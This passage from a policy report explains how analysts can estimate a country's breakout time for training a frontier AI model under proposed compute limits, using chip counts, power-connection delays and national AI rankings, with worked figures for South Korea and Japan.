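The table also shows the limit of this defence, since G wins only if someone keeps selling it 50,000 chips a year. If the sales stopped at the start, G would need four years for the smaller run and 40 for the larger, so money is mainly useful before a violation. Countries also differ in how well they could withstand a cut-off. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

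Money doesn't buy a quick connection to the electricity grid either. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled what makes a country attractive for data centres and found that the time it takes to get power matters most. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A centre that size could power about 62,000 H100s, which would complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months. A one-year wait for power would therefore more than double the breakout time.

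The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead Carnegie's ranking, whereas Tortoise put the Emirates 20th. Carnegie's list is probably the better guide to how quickly a state could expand its hardware over the next few years, although it too describes conditions for companies that obey the law and can buy chips freely.

### How to read a ranking for breakout

An analyst should ignore the rank and total score and start with the underlying figures, which are more useful. A few of these figures belong in a breakout estimate.

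| What the estimate needs | What to take from a ranking | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Listed supercomputers, as a minimum | H100-equivalents already running, by site and owner |
| Power | Electricity and grid scores, where an index has them | Megawatts at the largest sites, and time to connect a new one |
| Experienced teams | Notable models over several years | Which developers trained them, and who owns those developers |
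| Future chips | Investment in computing infrastructure | Domestic chip production, export licences and smuggling estimates |
| Starting point | Nothing | Weights held in the country, and the best published models |

An estimate of how fast a state could train a frontier model can ignore scores for AI laws, national strategies, public opinion, internet speed, landlines and online government services, as well as anything measured per person or per dollar of economic output. Publications and citations are worth a brief check if a country is new to the field, since a country with no researchers would need a long time to prepare. Once a country has some researchers, more papers hardly shorten the estimate.

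Investment totals are incomplete without the large companies' own capital spending, and narrower figures can be more useful. According to Liu, the United States received over 80% of the world's venture investment in computing infrastructure in 2025. That share is a better guide to where new data centres will be built than a total that includes start-ups selling chatbots.

Experience builds up over time, so model counts for the last three years are better evidence than a single year's count. Analysts should also identify who built the models. In South Korea, LG AI Research produced four of the eight notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI). To start quickly, the government would need LG's cooperation more than that of the country's thousands of other AI specialists.

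Direct counts can also mislead, and some websites turn them into new rankings without much checking. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the world's total stock at the end of 2025. The company took its main data from Epoch AI's list of clusters and probably counted planned sites along with working ones. Epoch AI's list has columns for each cluster's status and how certain its existence is, so users can remove planned or doubtful entries before adding up the rest.

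It also helps to distinguish scientific supercomputers, private companies' clusters and regional cloud centres, as Prabhakar and colleagues do. They warn that a machine's place in a published ranking does not show that it suits model training, and that having a general cloud region does not show that a country has a large cluster of AI chips.

Japan's ABCI 3.0, a publicly accessible supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, is a good example of an entry analysts can use. It could pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take it six and a half years. Japan's breakout time to the higher limit therefore depends almost entirely on privately owned chips.

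The estimate should be a range with a date and a stated limit. For South Korea in late 2026, the available figures suggest that a lack of skill would not slow preparation. The main gap is the number of chips already in the country. Stanford HAI names two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, among the three leading makers of the fast memory used in AI chips, which might help the country obtain or make more hardware later. If the government could gather 50,000 H100-equivalents at one site, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days. With 200,000, it would take about 72 days. South Korea's rankings, fourth in Stanford's and sixth in Tortoise's, do not help determine which of these chip counts is more realistic.
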